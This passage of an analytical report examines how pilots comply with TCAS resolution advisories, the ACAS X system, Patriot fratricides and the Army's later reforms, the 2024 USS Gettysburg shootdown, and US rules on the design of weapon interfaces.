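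Seeing the other aircraft is a weaker explanation for noncompliance than many people in aviation assume. If it were the main reason, compliance should be worst at low altitude, where pilots are more likely to spot other traffic. By the strict method, pilots correctly followed 27% of climb commands below 3,000 feet but only 14% above 29,000 feet. The low-altitude figure is based on only 11 commands, but the data show no sign that the problem disappears higher up. Pilots who do see an aircraft may also be looking at the wrong one.

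Many RAs look unnecessary in hindsight. In Europe, more than two-thirds of RAs began while the aircraft still had the separation controllers require. A typical case involves two aircraft about to level off 1,000 feet apart. TCAS has no data on their assigned altitudes, so it extrapolates their rapid climb and descent and predicts a collision. A pilot who knows that both aircraft are meant to level off may think the command is wrong, but can't be sure that the other crew will do so in time.

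Repeated false alarms probably affect an individual pilot less than they affect doctors who see dozens of prescription warnings a day. After the researchers discarded very brief RAs, the European data contained 1,256 first RAs in over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. Surprise and lack of practice therefore seem more likely to be problems than getting used to the alarms, although pilots may also hear from colleagues about RAs that seemed pointless.

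### Autopilot-flown commands and ACAS X

One way to deal with hesitation is to have the autopilot fly the command. EUROCONTROL's guide describes an Airbus function that does this if the autopilot is on. The pilot watches the vertical speed move into the green band and can take over to fly the maneuver by hand. The autopilot is designed to start the maneuver within 3 to 5 seconds and fly it at least as well as a pilot would.

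All Airbus A350s and A380s have an autopilot function that follows TCAS resolution advisories, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and of the A320 family used it. The autopilot's response doesn't depend on the crew hearing "Climb" correctly, but a crew that trusts the controller over TCAS can still disconnect the autopilot.

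Another Airbus function is meant to prevent unnecessary commands. After a traffic advisory, it makes the aircraft approach its assigned altitude more slowly, so that TCAS is less likely to predict a collision. This can conflict with a controller's instruction to maintain a certain vertical speed, in which case the crew has to intervene.

ACAS X, a family of systems whose development the FAA has funded since 2009, replaces TCAS's fixed rules for choosing a command with a table calculated in advance and carried on the aircraft. To build the table, engineers score each possible action in a huge number of situations, with penalties for collisions, needless alerts and reversals. About once a second, the aircraft's computer estimates the probable positions and speeds of both aircraft, looks them up in the table and picks the best action, which may be to do nothing.

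The pilot still gets a command in much the same form, without the probabilities behind it. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, replaces the confusing "Maintain vertical speed" reversal with "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW".

ICAO accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 in November 2022, and Europe approved it in March 2025. As of April 2025, it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers hadn't settled when they could supply the equipment. The Airbus autopilot function also wasn't yet available for ACAS Xa.

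### Why an engagement command is different

TCAS shows that a command can be the right format when people have seconds to act and can't check the computer's answer with their own eyes. Both conditions hold in missile defense. But the case for obeying TCAS also depends on mistakes doing little harm.

The Flight Safety Foundation, again drawing on FAA guidance, says that following an advisory usually takes an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude. The crew then returns to its clearance. If an unnecessary climb is one ten-thousandth as bad as failing to avoid a real collision, a pilot should obey whenever the chance of a collision is above about 0.01%. The same formula gave a threshold for firing of about 91% when a mistaken shot is ten times as bad as a missed missile. The TCAS figure is only illustrative, but under any plausible values, the break-even reliability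 for an "Engage" command is much higher than for a TCAS advisory.

| | TCAS command | Engagement command |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it was unnecessary | Usually a few hundred feet of altitude | A friendly aircraft and its crew |
| Chance to correct it | TCAS can weaken or reverse it within seconds | The crew may be able to abort the interceptor, but only until it hits |
| The other aircraft | Replies, and may coordinate its maneuver | May be an enemy trying to hide, or a friend who doesn't know a missile is coming |
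| Effect of a missing transponder reply | No command | Can make a friendly aircraft look hostile |

Unnecessary TCAS commands add risk because an aircraft that leaves its altitude may come near a third aircraft, and an excessive response makes that more likely. However, TCAS can handle several aircraft at once, and fewer than 1% of resolution advisories involve more than one threat.

A broken transponder has opposite effects in TCAS and Patriot. In September 2006, a business jet's transponder stopped working over Brazil without its crew noticing. The TCAS on an oncoming Boeing 737 could not detect the jet, and the jet's own TCAS went into standby. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. TCAS gave neither crew an advisory, which led both into an omission error. By contrast, the Tornado's missing IFF reply counted toward its classification as a missile. A rule to always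 follow the command is much safer when missing data prevents a command than when it helps to trigger one.

The rule that pilots follow an RA over a controller's conflicting instruction doesn't transfer easily to air defense either. It works for pilots because TCAS has newer data than the controller and because the other aircraft's crew is relying on them to comply. A battalion headquarters that tells a battery to hold fire may have information that the battery's computer lacks, such as a friendly aircraft's planned route. If the battery's crew followed the computer instead, they would disregard the information most likely to save that aircraft.

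"Hold fire" is closer to a TCAS command than "Engage" is, because a crew that holds fire can change its mind as long as an interceptor could still reach the target. If the crew had twenty seconds left in which to launch, and the console advised holding fire on a doubtful track for five seconds, an unnecessary hold would do little harm. With three seconds left, the same advice could let a missile through.

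## Changes to Patriot and to the rules on weapon displays since 2003

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to take back some control from the computer, whereas aviation authorities told hesitant pilots to obey TCAS. In extracts that Hawley quotes, the board called its approach a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and wanted crews to train for it on confusing scenarios with surprises they hadn't been briefed on.

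Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call the goal "positive human control". They mean that the crew decides whether to shoot or hold fire through conscious problem solving, not by consenting to the computer's recommendation without checking it.

### Weapon Safe

The Army's most direct change was to Patriot's default behavior. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which replaced the wartime workaround of putting launchers in standby. When Weapon Safe is on, the system engages a track only if an operator explicitly consents.

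Hawley writes that Weapon Safe has the same effect as standby "without the downside", the downside presumably being the risk of releasing an engagement that nobody meant to approve. Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the automatic launch at the F/A-18, although the director might still have approved the shot after seeing a convincing symbol. If the crew itself fired at the Tornado, as the British inquiry reported, Weapon Safe would have made no difference.

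The feature changes what happens when the operator does nothing, but it doesn't make a wrong label easier to notice. As with other systems that require consent, operators may also be unable to approve engagements fast enough in a saturation attack.

### PDB-6 and the Fire Coordination Center

The Army also rewrote much of Patriot's software. Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) was meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. During the operational test of PDB-6, the Army also tried out a new way of organizing crews, with a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post.

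Hawley compared this center to the combat information center on a Navy Aegis cruiser, where a larger team works with a wider picture of the airspace. If the plan succeeded, decisions to fire would move there from the existing battery and battalion consoles. Hawley saw the plan as an admission that two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone.

The center had to improve the crew's understanding of the situation while leaving enough time for a shot. These aims can conflict because consulting more people and gathering more data takes time. The center also depends on the network. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link, so a distant center could have helped it only by voice, if at all.

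A test unit trained for PDB-6 from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. It completed the scheduled training events, but its crews didn't reach the required level of performance. In the test itself, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. These conditions included dropped tracks, data attached to the wrong track and lost network connections. Many of the human errors seen in Iraq also recurred.

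These results show that the new software, new organization and existing training together had not solved the problem, but they don't show which part failed. A well-trained crew might have done much better with the same software, but skill at reading the screen can't fully correct for a dropped track. Hawley gives no count of the fratricides or of the engagements in which they could have happened, so it's also impossible to tell whether the rate had fallen since 2003.

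The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Hawley reports that the request to release the software to units still mostly did not address the human performance problems.

### How much evidence would show an improvement

Combat records can't easily show whether the changes worked. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, and two of them (18%) were fratricides. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. If it was 18%, the chance of 15 engagements in a row without a fratricide would be only about 5%, so such a run would be fairly good evidence of improvement.

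But the number of friendly aircraft nearby matters at least as much as the number of engagements. Two losses in 41,000 coalition flights is one in 20,500. At that rate, equally strong evidence would require about 61,000 comparable flights without a loss. Shooting down 50 missiles over a city with no friendly aircraft in the sky shows that a battery can hit missiles, but barely tests whether it can tell them from friendly aircraft.

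### Expertise and the screen

Hawley's main conclusion was that the Army needed expert crews more than better equipment. In Armed Forces Journal, he argues that understanding a situation takes far more than a display of icons, and that technology can amplify human expertise but can't replace it. Where an inexperienced operator may see only a red symbol, an expert knows what a missile's track should look like, which kinds of aircraft the classifier tends to mislabel and how much weight to give a missing IFF reply.

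Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate training for this kind of expertise. Experienced soldiers taught members of a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on specific weaknesses with feedback. Hawley reports positive results but no scores or comparison group. The Army then let units buy the extra training equipment, but it did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

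The Army's personnel system was another obstacle. Hawley cites research that operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army often moves them to other jobs before then. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, found that the latest Patriot software required expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard", which was nearly the same as the finding after the PDB-6 test.

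The Army tested the next major build, PDB-7, in 2012 and 2013. Gilmore's office found that training still didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. Many of the test unit's experienced operators had transferred out before the test, which made the problem worse.

There is a good case for Hawley's view, but "training" can also be an excuse for not fixing a poor display. Hawley himself found, in reviewing Patriot's history, that evaluators often dismissed human performance problems as training issues to be fixed later, and that most were never fixed. The experiments on displays also found differences between people with the same training.

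Hawley's team found that design changes and training were harder to separate than it had expected. Each design change altered how crews used the system and so required new training. For example, Weapon Safe gives operators a chance to refuse a shot, but they have to know when a refusal is justified. The 2006 training report listed "training for unreliable automation" among the problems air defense still had to solve.

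### The Army's newer command system

The Army is replacing Patriot's separate control stations with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects different radars and launchers through one network. An operator can fire a missile from one battery at a target that another unit's radar is tracking. An early user test in 2016 went badly because the software was unstable, but the Army approved full production in 2023 after further development and testing.

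The system combines several sensors' readings into one track. This could reduce errors like those of 2003, because a battery would no longer depend on its own radar, and a ghost caused by two Patriot radars shouldn't appear on a different kind of radar. But a combined track may look more certain than it is. If the computer attaches one aircraft's IFF reply to another aircraft's track, every console on the network can show the same mistake.

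Public descriptions of IBCS concentrate on its sensors, launchers and network, and give little detail about how its screens present a doubtful classification. It's therefore unclear whether operators can see that two radars disagree or only see the label the computer assigned. The Navy has connected its ships' radars for years, and its experience suggests that this detail matters.

### Aegis and USS Gettysburg

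Kahn and colleagues contrast the Navy's reliance on human judgment with the Army's reliance on automation. They attribute the Vincennes shootdown to the crew's failure to use correct information from Aegis, which is roughly the opposite of following a wrong label. Their comparison covers only a few disasters in two services with different missions, so it can't show which approach leads to fewer mistakes.

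A shootdown in the Red Sea tested the Navy's approach again in the early hours of December 22, 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but didn't fire at it.

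The Navy released its investigation a year later. In the official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. The summary doesn't mention the ship's displays.

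In press accounts of the full 152-page report, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" when they should have been "friendly", and The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the combat information center and didn't know the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. It is unclear from the accounts whether the Aegis computer or a sailor made that judgment. A track can be both identified as "unknown" and classified as a "missile", but the accounts clearly describe only the "unknown" identification as appearing on the screen. The shootdown is therefore weak evidence that a wrong computer label misled the crew.

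Nearly every source that could have corrected the mistake had problems:

| Source of information | Problem |
|---|---|
| IFF | Frequent faults during the deployment, including old replies left on the screen, encrypted replies not displayed and replies not matched with the network's tracks |
| Link 16, a data network through which friendly aircraft report their positions | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
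| The ship's own radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, while a helicopter landed |
| An airborne radar plane | Trouble with its radar |
| The air-defense plan | Not sent to every unit involved |

The ship's watch also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so an unknown track approaching the carrier looked more suspicious than it would have if they had been expecting two jets.

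Despite all this, the investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports. It also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. After the first missile, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but almost five minutes passed before the strike group's battle watch captain gave an order to stop.

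The investigation treats both shots as the captain's decision, so automatic firing doesn't appear to have been the cause. The Army had modeled its Fire Coordination Center on rooms like the one aboard Gettysburg. A larger team with a wider picture can still miss a mistake, especially when everyone on it shares the same false belief about which equipment is working.

### What "no reply" means when the receiver is broken

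The IFF fault is the clearest lesson for display design. Suppose a missile never sends an IFF reply, and a friendly aircraft fails to send one 5% of the time. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the ship's own equipment also loses half of all replies, the chance of seeing no reply from a friendly aircraft rises to

1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

When the ship's equipment is losing half the replies, the ship is only 1.9 times as likely to receive no reply from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If there is one missile for every ten friendly aircraft nearby, a contact with no reply then has a 16% chance of being a missile, compared with 67% when the equipment works.

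The words "no reply" look the same in both cases, so an operator needs to know the state of the equipment to interpret them. The new watch on Gettysburg didn't know it. A spoken warning could get lost at a change of shift, but a console could show the equipment's state beside the track, such as "no IFF reply; ship's IFF degraded", whenever it could detect the fault.

Navy officers told The War Zone that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Because it changed the software and training together, a lower error rate in future wouldn't show which change had helped.

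### Friendly fire in 2026

At least two incidents in 2026 could be mistaken for further evidence about air-defense consoles. On March 2, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses and said the cause was under investigation.

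That statement left open whether the missiles came from the ground. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* then described reports that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired all three missiles. Air Data News noted that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defense ministry had publicly confirmed which weapon was involved. These accounts don't establish what classification, if any, was displayed.

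On December 4, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes CENTCOM as attributing the incident to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That rules out an air-defense battery or ship, though the attacking crew may have had similar trouble identifying the F-16 on a cockpit display.

### What US rules require of an interface

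The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the system's status, and make clear how to switch functions on and off.

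The 2023 version of the directive doesn't require a confidence cue for each track. Its requirement for feedback on system status comes closer to addressing the problem on Gettysburg, since a broken IFF receiver is part of that status. But the directive doesn't specify how prominent the feedback must be or whether it must appear beside the affected tracks.

The directive also does not forbid a prompt that lets the weapon fire unless the operator vetoes it. It exempts from its special senior-level review some weapons that fire automatically under human supervision, including those that defend staffed bases and crewed ships against saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond. This exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do in their automatic modes.

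MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human-engineering standard (revised in 2020 as 1472H), is more detailed but also more general, covering controls, displays, labels and alarms on equipment of all kinds. It doesn't specify how an air-defense console should mark a doubtful classification or what should happen when an operator doesn't answer an engagement prompt. Its rules against accidental activation would make a preselected "Engage" button hard to justify, but they aren't meant to prevent hasty approval.

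Early evaluations of Patriot concentrated on what Hawley calls "1472 issues", such as whether symbols are legible and buttons are within reach. A console can pass these checks and still give its crew an impossible job, such as finding an error in ten seconds when the screen doesn't show it.

Another standard, MIL-STD-2525, which sets the symbols for military maps, does include a simple confidence cue. It separates "assumed friend" from "friend" and "suspect" from "hostile", and recent versions draw the tentative categories with a dashed outline instead of a solid one. The dashed outline shows doubt about which side an object belongs to, but not about whether it is an aircraft or a missile, the judgment that went wrong in 2003.

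In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defensive systems with very little time to respond, so it would probably have little effect on Patriot and Aegis.

Five seconds is also very short for checking a track. With the invented checking times used earlier, whose median was 12 seconds, an operator would find only 4% of detectable errors in that time. The proposal as summarized also doesn't appear to rule out acceptance by default, since a prompt could count down from five and then fire.

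The group's second proposal may be more useful for displays. Before awarding a contract for a military AI system, the government would need a document listing the system's known failure modes, the data used to train it and the uses it is suited to. The proposal is aimed at machine-learning systems, whose errors are harder to trace than those of the fixed rules in Patriot and Aegis. But the Army needed something similar in 2003, when Patriot crews didn't know, as testers did, that the system misclassified aircraft. A list of failure modes would have helped those crews only if the Army had used it in their training and console displays as well as in contracting.
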